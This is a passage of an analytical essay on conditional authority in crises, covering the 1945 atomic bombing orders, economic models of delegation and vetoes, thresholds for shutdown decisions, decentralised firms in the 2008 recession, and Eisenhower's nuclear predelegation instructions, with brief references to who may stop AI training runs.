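# Delegating release, override and shutdown decisions in crises: conditional authority from nuclear command to AI developers

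## What is handed over when a crisis decision is delegated

A conditional authorisation is permission, given in advance, to take a specified action if specified conditions are met. People in charge of dangerous things use it when they expect that a decision will be needed before anyone can consult them. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised military commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to ask him. An electricity company may let control-room staff shut down a reactor without calling a manager, and an AI developer may decide in advance who can stop a training run. The original holder of the authority is the principal, and whoever may receive it is the agent.

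Giving commanders permission, before any crisis begins, to use nuclear weapons is usually called predelegation. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a study of nuclear and cyber war, Feaver and Geers describe a leader who authorises military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". The orders for the atomic bombing of Japan predated any such policy but raised most of the same problems.

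### The orders of July and August 1945

On 25 July 1945 General Thomas Handy, acting chief of staff of the US Army, wrote to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. His order, *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945), directed a special bomber unit to drop its first atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. More bombs would follow on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", meaning the staff of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the weapon.

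General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, drafted the order to use the bomb. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. According to *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009), President Harry Truman almost certainly discussed it with them but never signed it or any other order to use the bomb. The air commanders had asked Marshall for formal written authority, apparently because they did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

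Handy sent Spaatz an order rather than a permission, so Spaatz had to carry it out. But Spaatz's officers could choose the day, choose among the target cities, and drop the next bomb without asking again.

A B-29 bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and forecasters then predicted bad weather for 11 August, the planned date of the second attack. Wellerstein (2020), in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*, writes that officials on Tinian, the island air base, judged that the existing order covered them, consulted nobody in Washington and assembled the next bomb in a marathon session. Groves, however, claimed in a memoir passage that appears in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief* that he himself accepted the technical risk of moving the attack to 9 August. Truman did not choose the day in either account. The crew spent 45 minutes looking for Kokura through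 cloud or smoke, gave up, and bombed Nagasaki.

On 10 August Groves (1945) informed Marshall that a third bomb was ahead of schedule and should be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that the bomb was not to be dropped "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told the cabinet he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

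Historians disagree about how much Truman had decided before that day. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice to use the bomb, while Robert Norris thinks he chose only to leave existing plans alone. Alex Wellerstein goes further in a 2025 book on Truman and the bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) summarises his argument that Truman inherited a project that ran itself, was comfortable leaving nearly every decision to subordinates, and probably did not understand that more bombs would follow the first. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein calls the stop order Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb during the war. Part of his case rests on omissions. As Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* points out, Stimson's notes of his briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians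 would die, but this is weak evidence of what Stimson said aloud. The evidence about the bombing schedule, discussed below, is firmer.

### The parts of a conditional authorisation

Feaver and Geers argue that under predelegation, elected leaders keep legal authority while commanders gain conditional authority in practice. Something close to this happened in 1945, when Truman remained commander-in-chief but others chose the day of the atomic bombing. How much authority passed to them depends on several separate terms, only some of which Handy put in writing.

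| Part | What it settles | The directive of 25 July 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may act | General Spaatz; in practice, officials on Tinian as well |
| Trigger | What must be true first | A date after about 3 August and clear weather; for later bombs, a finished bomb |
| Verification | How the holder establishes that the trigger holds | Weather aircraft radio back reports; the bomber's crew must see the target |
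| Scope | Which actions, targets and period | Four named cities; no limit on the number of bombs and no end date |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides in time | Attacks continue as bombs become ready |
| Recall | How the principal takes the authority back | No clause |
| Reporting | What the holder must tell the principal, and when | No duty to report back before the next bomb |
| Restart authority | Who may approve resuming after a stop | No clause; from 10 August, Truman |

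The trigger was the weather, which was easy to check but unrelated to the purpose of the bombing, which was to make Japan's government surrender. The Japanese high command sent a physicist, Yoshio Nishina, to Hiroshima, and he did not confirm until 8 August that the weapon was atomic. The second bomb was dropped the next morning, sooner than planned, because of a forecast. A trigger closer to the purpose would have depended on Tokyo's response, which officers on a Pacific island could not verify. Anyone who writes a trigger has to balance how closely it matches the purpose against how well the person on the spot can verify it.

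Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argue that the bombing of Nagasaki could have been avoided if senior people in Washington had kept tight control of the bomb, since Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Robert Maddox replies that without a second bomb, Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Burr's collection presents both positions without settling the dispute. Even if Maddox is right, his argument defends the attack but not the procedure, because nobody had asked the officers on Tinian to judge what Japanese hardliners would think.

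Handy reserved all public discussion of the weapon to Stimson and Truman, and forbade field commanders to issue communiqués without specific prior authority. A commander therefore needed clearance from Washington to release a news story but not to bomb a second city.

Truman's intervention on 10 August mostly changed the default. Attacks had been going to continue unless somebody stopped them, but now there would be none unless Truman ordered one. The aircraft, the crews and the production line stayed as they were. The change also gave Truman the authority to restart attacks. Spaatz recommended Tokyo as the next target on 10 August and again, with "utmost urgency", on 14 August, and both times the reply was that the decision was still pending.

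### Why a leader may not know enough

Leaders delegate partly because they lack information, but they can lack it in different ways, and delegation helps with some of these more than others.

When neither the principal nor the agent has the relevant facts, delegation helps only if the agent will later see something the principal will not. Wellerstein writes that the effect atomic attacks would have on the Japanese cabinet's will to fight was "a complete unknown". After the first test, Groves thought ending the war might take three bombs, perhaps four. Handing the decision to Spaatz did not reduce this uncertainty, because he knew no more about the cabinet than Truman did.

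In other cases the facts exist but only subordinates have them. On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram that listed the first bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and the second for about 24 August. Those dates covered only the plutonium design just tested in New Mexico. An untested uranium bomb, the one dropped on Hiroshima, would be ready at almost the same time as the first. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks it unclear whether Truman ever grasped that two bombs would fall in quick succession. The people running the operation knew they would. Groves (1945), in *Plan of Operations*, a memorandum to Marshall also dated 24 July, listed both designs and specified an initial gap of three days between bombs.

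A clearer telegram would have prevented this. When subordinates have the facts, the principal can either delegate the decision to them or have them send the facts up, which is often easy. Truman was available. On the morning of 8 August, Washington time, Stimson was briefing him in person on the destruction of Hiroshima, and by Wellerstein's account the Nagasaki mission was already under way. Nobody asked Truman about the mission because they were not required to.

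The remaining case is a leader who cannot be reached in time. In late July, Stimson needed Truman, who was in Germany for the Potsdam conference, to approve a revised press statement about the bomb by 1 August. He planned to send the draft by courier, and in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President* he asked for authority to have the White House release the statement anyway if the courier did not arrive in time. Although it concerned a much smaller matter, the request is a clear example of conditional authorisation, with a holder, a trigger and a narrow scope.

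The case for delegation is strongest when nobody above can receive a report. Feaver and Geers make this the main argument for nuclear predelegation: an enemy might kill the president or cut the lines to the forces, and instructions written beforehand would then take the place of the orders the president would have given. Theorists of delegation have modelled formally whether the delay of asking does more harm than an agent's mistakes. That question arises only once it is clear which kind of ignorance the leader has.

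### Release and shutdown

A release decision lets something dangerous happen, such as firing a weapon, opening a dam or deploying an AI model. A shutdown decision stops something that is already running, such as a reactor, an oil platform or a training run. Either decision can go wrong in two ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes two possible disasters when a president hears that missiles are on the way. The president may doubt a real attack and not respond, or may respond to a false alarm with missiles that nobody can recall. With a shutdown, the errors are stopping when there is no danger (a false stop) and failing to stop when there is (a missed stop).

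The two kinds of decision differ most in whether people can undo them. The attack on Nagasaki was irreversible, but Truman could reverse the halt and nearly did. On the afternoon of 14 August he told the British ambassador that he now had "no alternative" but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. Japan's surrender arrived soon after. By the time the war ended, the halt had changed only who would decide on the next attack. It had not delayed one, because on Groves's own timetable no third bomb could have fallen before 17 August.

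When a stop is this easy to reverse and the harm it guards against is permanent, there is a good case for letting more people order a stop than a release, and on weaker evidence. The case weakens quickly when stopping also does harm, as it often does. A power station that shuts down in a cold spell leaves homes without heat. An operator who closes a dam's gates to protect a town downstream lets the reservoir rise behind them, and a company that withdraws an AI model takes it away from everyone whose work depends on it. Some stops also cannot be reversed. If an air-defence crew switches off its radar and an attack comes while it is off, switching it back on cannot undo the damage.

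Nuclear planners face both dangers in what they call the always/never problem: a weapon must always work when its use is properly ordered, and must never go off otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that measures that serve one demand can compromise the other. For instance, giving junior commanders the power to fire nuclear weapons makes it harder for an enemy to disarm the country with a first strike, but also makes it easier for someone to use a weapon without authority or in confusion.

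Feaver also warned against features that would make the system "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". If an adversary believes that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. A mechanism meant to prevent war can therefore make war more likely if it blocks launches too readily.

### Two meanings of "override"

Norris described Truman's part in the bombing as "a decision not to override previous plans". In this sense, a superior overrides by reversing subordinates' decisions or an earlier order. "Countermand" is a clearer word for this, and Truman's order of 10 August was a countermand.

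"Override" can also refer to a subordinate's recognised right to depart from a standing rule or order in an emergency. In the plan of 24 July, Groves gave this override right to two officers from the project's technical staff, who would fly aboard the bomber. Their knowledge of the weapon qualified them to "render final judgment" if an emergency required a departure from the tactical plan. Groves was allowing for trouble with the bomb or the flight, and gave nobody on the aircraft a say in whether to bomb Japan.

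A countermand is useful when a superior sees something that people lower down do not, and it needs a working line of communication. An override right is for someone who can see that the plan no longer fits the situation and has no time to explain this to anyone. An organisation can have either without the other, and someone who reads in a manual that "the override rests with the commander" may not be able to tell which power the commander has.

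According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), Groves and Marshall had agreed to hold back the third bomb's material until 13 August to give Japan time to surrender. No word had come from Tokyo by then. By his own account, Groves could not reach Stimson or Marshall that day, and neither he nor Handy thought he had the authority to wait any longer. Groves nevertheless asked Handy to tell Marshall that he was "exceeding my instructions" and would ship nothing until they had spoken. He also reported that Marshall told him some days later how glad he was. Wellerstein distrusts Groves on this subject because the records of that week show him working to get the next bomb ready as soon as possible. Even so, Marshall's note of 10 August did leave a gap in the instructions, since it covered dropping the bomb on Japan but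 not whether to keep shipping it to the Pacific.

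## When delegation beats asking the leader

General Groves was hurrying to get the next atomic bomb ready, and he knew far more than General Marshall about when that would be. Like Groves, people to whom a leader might delegate a crisis decision often know more than the leader and want something slightly different. Delegating skews decisions toward the agent's preferences, but a leader who doesn't delegate may decide wrongly for lack of information. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly with companies and legislatures in mind.

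### The standard example

Suppose a manager must settle how much water to release from a dam. On a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is the most the manager could ever want, the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere in between. An operator at the dam can see the right amount, θ, but the manager, in a distant office, cannot. The operator worries more about the dam than about the fields downstream, and would always like to release θ + b, where b is the operator's bias. Losses are quadratic, so missing the right amount by twice as much does four times the harm. (The dam and all its figures are illustrative.)

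If the manager lets the operator decide, every release is too large by b, and the loss is b². If the manager decides without asking, the best guess is 0.5 and the average loss is 1/12, about 0.083. Delegation therefore gives a lower average loss whenever b is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.289, which is more than a quarter of the whole range.

The manager could also telephone, ask for the figure and then decide. But the operator has a reason to exaggerate, so the manager discounts the figure, which gives the operator a reason to exaggerate more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the operator can credibly report only which of N ranges the right amount falls in. The manager then releases the middle of that range. With b = 0.1 there are two ranges, split at 0.3. An operator who sees exactly 0.3 wants to release 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, the amounts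 the manager would release for the two ranges, so the operator gains nothing by lying.

The average loss from this kind of reporting is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the imprecision that would remain if all the ranges were equally wide. The second is the extra loss that arises because the operator's bias makes them unequal. N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so even two ranges require b below 0.25.

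Delegation does better whenever the operator can tell the manager anything useful. The second term is exactly b² with two ranges and larger with more, and the first term is always positive, so the manager loses more by listening and deciding than the b² lost by delegating. When b is 0.25 or more, the reports carry no information and the manager can only guess.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a leader should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask that agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the leader's uncertainty. If a crisis makes the leader more uncertain, the leader should therefore be willing to delegate to a more biased agent.

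### Limiting what the agent may do

Bengt Holmström, who first worked on delegation in 1977, studied a leader who can commit in advance to a set of permitted actions. His *On The Theory of Delegation* started a large literature on which set is best. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, work through the same case as the dam, where the best set is every action up to a ceiling of 1 − b. The operator still overshoots by b below the ceiling. An operator who would like to go higher stops at the ceiling, which is also what the manager would choose knowing only that the operator wanted at least that much. The ceiling reduces the loss from b² to b²(1 − 4b/3).

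| Bias b | Manager guesses | Operator reports, manager decides | Operator decides freely | Operator decides up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

The ceiling hardly matters for a nearly trustworthy operator, but for a strongly biased one it determines whether delegation is better than guessing. Delegation with a ceiling beats guessing for any bias b up to 0.5, compared with 0.289 without one. In terms of conditional authorisation, the ceiling is a limit on scope.

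Arve and Honryo then let the manager be reachable some of the time. If the operator gets through, the manager learns the truth and decides; otherwise, the operator must stay within the ceiling. This leaves aside what the operator might infer from the silence. The best ceiling is now 1 − b/√(1 − r), where r is the chance of getting through. With b = 0.1, a manager who never answers should set the ceiling at 0.9, one who answers three times in four should set it at 0.8, and one who answers 96 times in 100 should set it at 0.5. A lower ceiling gives the operator more reason to call, which matters more when the manager is likely to answer. By this reasoning, Handy's directive of July 1945 was too broad, because it set no limit on the number of bombs even though Stimson could brief the president in person.

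They also consider a manager with two identical operators and time for only one call. The manager does best to make one operator get approval for every release and let the other act alone up to the usual ceiling, rather than be half available to both.

All of this assumes that the manager cannot check what the operator reports. Arve and Honryo also consider an agent who can prove the facts, and find that the agent always reveals them. If the two then decide together and the agent's wishes get weight a, between 0 and 1, the loss is a²b². At b = 0.1, this is better than delegation with a ceiling unless a is above about 0.93. A manager who keeps the whole decision loses nothing. So if the manager gets instrument readings as quickly as the control room does, most of the informational case for delegating disappears, and the remaining reason to delegate is the time it takes to get an answer.

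### Formal and real authority

The dam operator knows the right amount without trying, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked what happens when people have to work to become informed. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a proposal usually does best to approve it, so a well-informed subordinate can have real authority without any formal authority.

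In their model, the principal learns which project is best with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The agent's favourite project is also the principal's with probability α. The principal's favourite is worth 1 to the principal, and any other outcome is worth 0. The principal's expected payoff is E + (1 − E)eα with formal authority and eα + (1 − e)E after delegating. Keeping authority is better by eE(1 − α), because the right to overrule helps only when both sides know the answer and they disagree. If delegating didn't change either side's effort, it would never be better for the principal.

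But delegating also raises the agent's effort, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find out the right answer. If E and e are both 0.5 and α is 0.8, keeping authority yields 0.70 and delegating yields 0.65. If the freedom to decide raises e to 0.9, delegating yields 0.77, without subtracting anything for the effort. A shift crew can't learn much more about its plant during a ten-minute emergency, so in a crisis this benefit depends on the crew having studied and rehearsed beforehand because it expected to make the decision.

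Aghion and Tirole also identify urgency as one reason leaders lose control of decisions they never delegated. In their model, a boss can spend time checking a proposal, but each hour of checking loses an hour of the proposal's benefit. The shorter the deadline, the less checking is worthwhile, and if the agent is trustworthy enough, the boss approves at once. A rule that reserves urgent decisions for the leader may therefore change only who signs them. They add, without modelling it fully, that an agent may have a motive to delay a proposal the boss would reject. A sensible boss would be more suspicious of last-minute proposals.

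The other way is overload. A boss with many subordinates knows less about each one's work and approves more of it. Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation does best with a somewhat overloaded boss, because subordinates show more initiative when they can see that the boss has no time to interfere. A mere promise not to interfere would not convince them. In a crisis nobody has planned the overload, and a leader handling six emergencies at once may just approve whatever is recommended for each.

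A middle course, called contingent delegation, lets the agent act without prior approval and the principal reverse the action afterwards. Reversal is burdensome, so the principal steps in only when the stakes outweigh the burden. This suits decisions that are easy to undo, as many shutdowns are, but not a missile launch, which cannot be undone.

They expect organisations to delegate mainly decisions that matter relatively little to the principal. This counts against delegating grave decisions, and few decisions matter more to a president than using a nuclear weapon. A case for predelegation therefore has to rest on the time and information that a president may lack.

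### Why a veto can make things worse

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the leader's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest with the delegate is extreme, even though the leader need not use the veto.

The dam example shows why. Suppose b is 0.1 and the manager can only accept the operator's proposal or fall back on a standing release of 0.5. The operator knows the right amount is 0.58 but wants to release 0.68. A manager who heard "0.68" and subtracted the bias would get 0.58 and keep the standing release, because it misses by 0.08 while the proposal misses by 0.10. So the operator asks for slightly more than 0.70, which an honest operator would do only when the standing release was the worse choice. The manager knows that operators do this and can no longer take a request for about 0.70 at face value. The manager therefore loses information, and the releases that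 go ahead are still too large.

In *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) argue that a veto combines the faults of taking advice and of delegating fully. A leader who takes advice and decides freely gets noisy information, though the leader's actions are right on average. An agent with full authority uses all the information they have but chooses actions that are too high. Their example is a doctor who earns more by treating more, and a patient who can refuse treatment but not prescribe it. The doctor shades the diagnosis to avoid a refusal, which can hurt the patient more than the extra treatment would.

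Dessein's veto result also had a technical weakness, because a veto game has many possible equilibria and Dessein used the most informative one then known. Lubensky and Schmidbauer strengthened the result by proving that no more informative equilibrium exists in that setting. But they also showed that the result reverses easily when some situations are more likely than others. This helps to explain why Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, had found the veto superior in another reasonable model. Theory therefore does not support a general rule against vetoes, but it does give good reason to expect that a leader who can only approve or reject will receive proposals designed to win approval.

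A leader can also keep the decision but give up some of the options. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a leader who promises, before hearing the agent's report, to choose only from a short list of options that each lean somewhat towards what the agent wants. The agent then has less reason to distort the report, and the leader can do better than by delegating. This works only if the leader keeps the promise, because after hearing the report the leader would like to adjust any option on the list.

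### Where the assumptions fail in a crisis

In the dam example, an operator with a bias of 0.1 always misses by exactly 0.1, and no decision destroys the town. Real crisis decisions carry a small chance of an enormous loss, which can justify a veto. Suppose the veto distorts proposals enough to cause an average loss of 0.02 per decision, and one catastrophic release would cause a loss of 1,000. The veto is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one such release per 50,000 decisions. A nuclear power could reasonably accept worse information on ordinary days in exchange for that protection.

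The manager is also assumed to know the operator's bias, which is a lot to assume about a stranger under stress. If nine operators in ten have a bias of 0.05 and the tenth has a bias of 1, the average bias is 0.145, well below 0.289. Yet free delegation then loses 0.102 on average, more than guessing does, and nearly all of that loss comes from the tenth operator. A ceiling of 0.9 cuts the average loss to about 0.027, which makes delegation worthwhile again. A manager who doesn't know the operator's bias therefore has a stronger reason to limit the operator's scope tightly than to keep the decision.

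The operator may be uninformed too. If the operator has a chance q of seeing nothing, and in that case releases 0.5 + b, the loss from delegating becomes b² + q/12. At q = 0.5, the largest tolerable bias drops from 0.289 to 0.204. An operator who is wrong but feels certain would do more damage than one who sees nothing. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, found that the best set of permitted actions can also change shape, remaining a single range when the bias is large but having gaps when it is small or medium.

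*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) also finds gaps in the agent's permitted choices, but does so by assuming that only a few distinct situations are possible. In one example, a judge thinks that jurors are too ready to convict the defendant of something. If the evidence shows either murder or no crime, the judge tells them not to settle on manslaughter, because the compromise would tempt them to convict when they should acquit. A crisis plan might leave out a halfway option for the same reason. Anesi and Seidmann also found that a leader facing a moderately biased agent can do better with an amateur who cannot tell some situations apart than with a full expert. This gives some support for delegating to junior staff, but only if the leader knows exactly which situations they confuse.

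### When to stop, and when to ask first

Many crisis decisions are yes or no, unlike the choice of how much water to release. If a manager always follows an operator's advice to stop, the outcome is the same as if the operator had the authority, apart from the delay. So for shutdown decisions, the choice between delegating and asking the leader depends less on distorted reports and more on how much harm the delay does and how sure anyone needs to be before stopping.

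Let C be the loss from stopping when there is no danger, H the loss from failing to stop when there is, and p the probability that the danger is real. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)C and carrying on has an expected loss of pH, so stopping is better when p is greater than C/(C + H).

For example, a false stop at a plant might cost $0.2m and a missed one might do $49.8m of harm (a $50m accident, less the $0.2m that stopping would have cost). The threshold for stopping is then 0.2/50, or a 0.4% chance of an accident, which is far below the level at which most people would say they believed there was a danger. When the evidence is right at the threshold, 249 stops in 250 will turn out to have been unnecessary, but each will still have been the right decision.

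Managers who punish false stops can easily undo this by biasing operators against shutting down. If an operator fears consequences that feel as bad as losing another $2m, the operator's private threshold rises to 2.2/52, or about 4.2%, which is roughly ten times too high. The same formula can give a much higher threshold for release. If a mistaken missile launch would be 99 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, nobody should launch without being at least 99% certain that the attack is real.

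At the same illustrative plant, suppose reaching someone senior takes two hours. The operator puts the probability of danger at 2%, and a real danger would do $10m of harm an hour. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 2% of $20m, or $0.4m. Even if the senior person always gets the answer right, asking can save at most $0.196m, which is the $0.2m cost of a false stop multiplied by the 98% chance that the stop is false. Because waiting costs more than asking can save, the operator should stop the plant without asking.

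The break-even wait is 59 minutes. If the senior person's advice would prevent only half of the false stops, it falls to about 29 minutes. It rises if a false stop is more expensive. If a false stop cost $5m, asking could save up to $4.9m, and the operator should call the senior person. Operators therefore need to know roughly how long an answer usually takes, but manuals seldom include this.

The example also leaves out a less harmful option, stopping first and asking afterwards. The senior person then decides about the restart, and the operator's mistake can cause nothing worse than a false stop. Contingent delegation works well here because, as Aghion and Tirole argue, the principal can reverse the action with little loss. It works less well if restarting takes days or if stopping is itself dangerous, because C is then no longer small and grows while everybody waits for permission to resume.

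Few people can tell a probability of 0.4% from one of 2%, so whoever sets the threshold has to turn it into something a crew can observe, such as a pressure reading or two alarms that agree.

### What happened to decentralised firms in the Great Recession

Direct evidence on who should decide in a crisis is scarce, because organisations rarely assign authority at random before one. The best large study, *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), compared companies that had given plant managers more power before the 2008 financial crisis with companies that had given them less.

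They used two surveys. In the first, interviewers questioned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, mostly in the summer of 2006. They asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on new products, marketing and hiring. Sales data were available for 1,330 of the 2,351 firms. The second, by the US Census Bureau, gave them data on about 8,800 plants with headquarters elsewhere. They measured how badly the recession hit each industry mainly by the change in its exports between 2006–07 and 2008–09.

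In the parts of the international sample where exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and by about 11.8% at centralised firms, a statistically significant gap of 3.6 percentage points. Where exports held up, there was almost no gap. The American plants showed a similar difference of 3.5 points. Before 2008 the two kinds of firm had grown at similar rates, and the gap closed again after about five years. Productivity also held up better at decentralised firms in both samples, but the results for profits and market value were clear only in the American sample.

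There is a serious case for centralising in bad times, which the study models. A recession forces firms to close projects and lay off staff, which local managers may resist, so each disagreement costs the firm more. But turbulence also makes it harder for headquarters to tell from a plant's results whether its manager chose well. In an illustrative calculation using the study's formula, quadrupling the noise in results cuts headquarters' chance of working this out from 100% to 40%. Disagreements would then have to cost two and a half times as much for centralising to be as attractive as before.

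Aghion and colleagues think that turbulence explains their results. They measured it by how many products plants added and dropped, and decentralised plants did relatively better in industries where this turnover rose most. When they controlled for turnover, the link with falling exports weakened by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their view but leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

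The firms had chosen their own structures, so well-run firms might both delegate more and survive recessions better. The researchers tested for this by adding many controls, comparing plants within the same firm and checking for false effects in the years before the crisis, and the result held up. The American survey is also limited because it asked managers in 2010 to recall how things had worked in 2005, and plants that had closed before the survey could not answer. The researchers also expect decentralisation to be the wrong choice in many environments.

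The bigger problem with applying the study to a reactor or a missile battery is that it covers a different kind of decision. Plant managers were choosing products and staff over months, and a bad choice cost sales. The study is decent evidence that local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a subordinate should be free to do something irreversible in ten minutes.

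A newer study, *Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Lambert and Wagner, 2025), comes somewhat closer because it concerns officials who look for danger. It examines a reform that moved decisions about some bank branches to a lower level of the supervising authority. The lower-level supervisors were better at detecting misconduct and judging its severity, especially where local conditions were most uncertain. This fits the idea that information gets lost on its way up, though bank supervisors do not have to decide within minutes either.

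The recession study bears on when to settle these questions, because firms were slow to change how much they delegated. In 1920 a committee of young managers at DuPont, the American chemicals company, proposed giving each product division its own authority, and senior executives objected. As losses spread in the slump that followed, one of those executives, Frederick Pickard, called for a "dictator" with full power to meet the crisis, while another, Fletcher Brown, wanted to decentralise. Brown's side won in September 1921, after the company had suffered major losses on every product except explosives.

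## Writing the trigger: advance authority to use nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower took years to settle the wording of his advance permission to use nuclear weapons. He approved an authorisation for air defence in April 1956, a much broader one in May 1957, and detailed instructions to commanders in January 1959, which were revised until May 1960. The US government has since declassified large parts of these documents, so outsiders can see how he and his staff tried to define when commanders could use nuclear weapons.

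### Air defence

The easiest case for advance authority was shooting down bombers. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time were inaccurate, and a nuclear explosion could make up for poor aim. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reproduces the panel's reasoning. Crews had to engage the bombers far from their targets, which left little time to ask the president, so the panel wanted "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It expected almost no harm on the ground, since all the air-defence weapons together had about the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

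Eisenhower's authorisation of April 1956 covered the United States, its territories and possessions, and the air defence zones off its coasts. Censors have removed a third area from the published text. General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, explained the policy in a magazine interview in September 1957. He said his officers could use any weapon they had, without consulting anybody, "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system", though they would probably be on the phone when the weapon went off. The Pentagon had cleared the interview but later sent a message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge ignored it because he could not tell from the wording whether it applied to his command.

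According to the historian Christopher Bright, these weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal by 1961. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, senior defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, because they had not realised how completely the plans relied on nuclear ones.

### Drafting the instructions

A February 1957 draft, apparently written jointly by the State and Defense Departments, covered much more than air defence. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes the draft's conditions as very broad, covering a hostile attack nearly anywhere. A commander could act if he could not get a decision from the president, or if "in the judgment of the operational commander" there was no time for one. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number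 to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president afterwards.

On 15 May 1957, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept giving the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, advance authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president. Eisenhower approved the authorisation a week later, but it could not take effect until the Defense Department wrote instructions, the State Department agreed to them and Eisenhower approved them.

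The two departments then argued mostly about allies. Dulles worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. At a meeting on 27 June 1958, Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, adds that the president was uneasy about how far down the chain of command the authority might go. Eisenhower said that giving it to a "local commander" "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation.

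Eisenhower trusted his top commanders to obey, but he feared that one of them could misread a loosely worded sentence. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to make sure the wording did not amount to "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself. He had evidently concluded by then that the text alone was not enough, and he also asked Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions.

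### Who could act, and for how long

The Joint Chiefs of Staff turned the general instructions into a separate version for each commander. The most readable is the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The authority went to "Authorizing Commanders", the heads of the large commands responsible for a region or a mission, such as Europe, the Atlantic or SAC. They could use nuclear weapons on their own authority "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" waiting for a decision by the president or whoever was empowered to act for him. The earlier draft had explicitly left this to the commander's judgment. The new wording presented the condition as a matter of fact, and "clearly" made it stricter, but the commander was still the only person in a position to judge whether it was met.

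SAC's version lists three uses: defending the United States against attack by sea, defending American forces abroad or in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* lists only the second and third. The 1956 authorisation continued to cover air defence.

The authority lasted "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or a successor. Each commander also had to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation", a phrase that came from Eisenhower's tightening of the drafts. The readable text contains no method for ensuring this, though the missing pages may. Censors withheld three of the nine pages in SAC's version, four of nine in the European one and six of eleven in the Atlantic one. The 23-page general instructions,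 released in 2001, also have gaps.

### What counted as an attack

James Lay went through the August 1958 draft clause by clause in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. He was executive secretary of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, and was good at spotting where a definition would fail.

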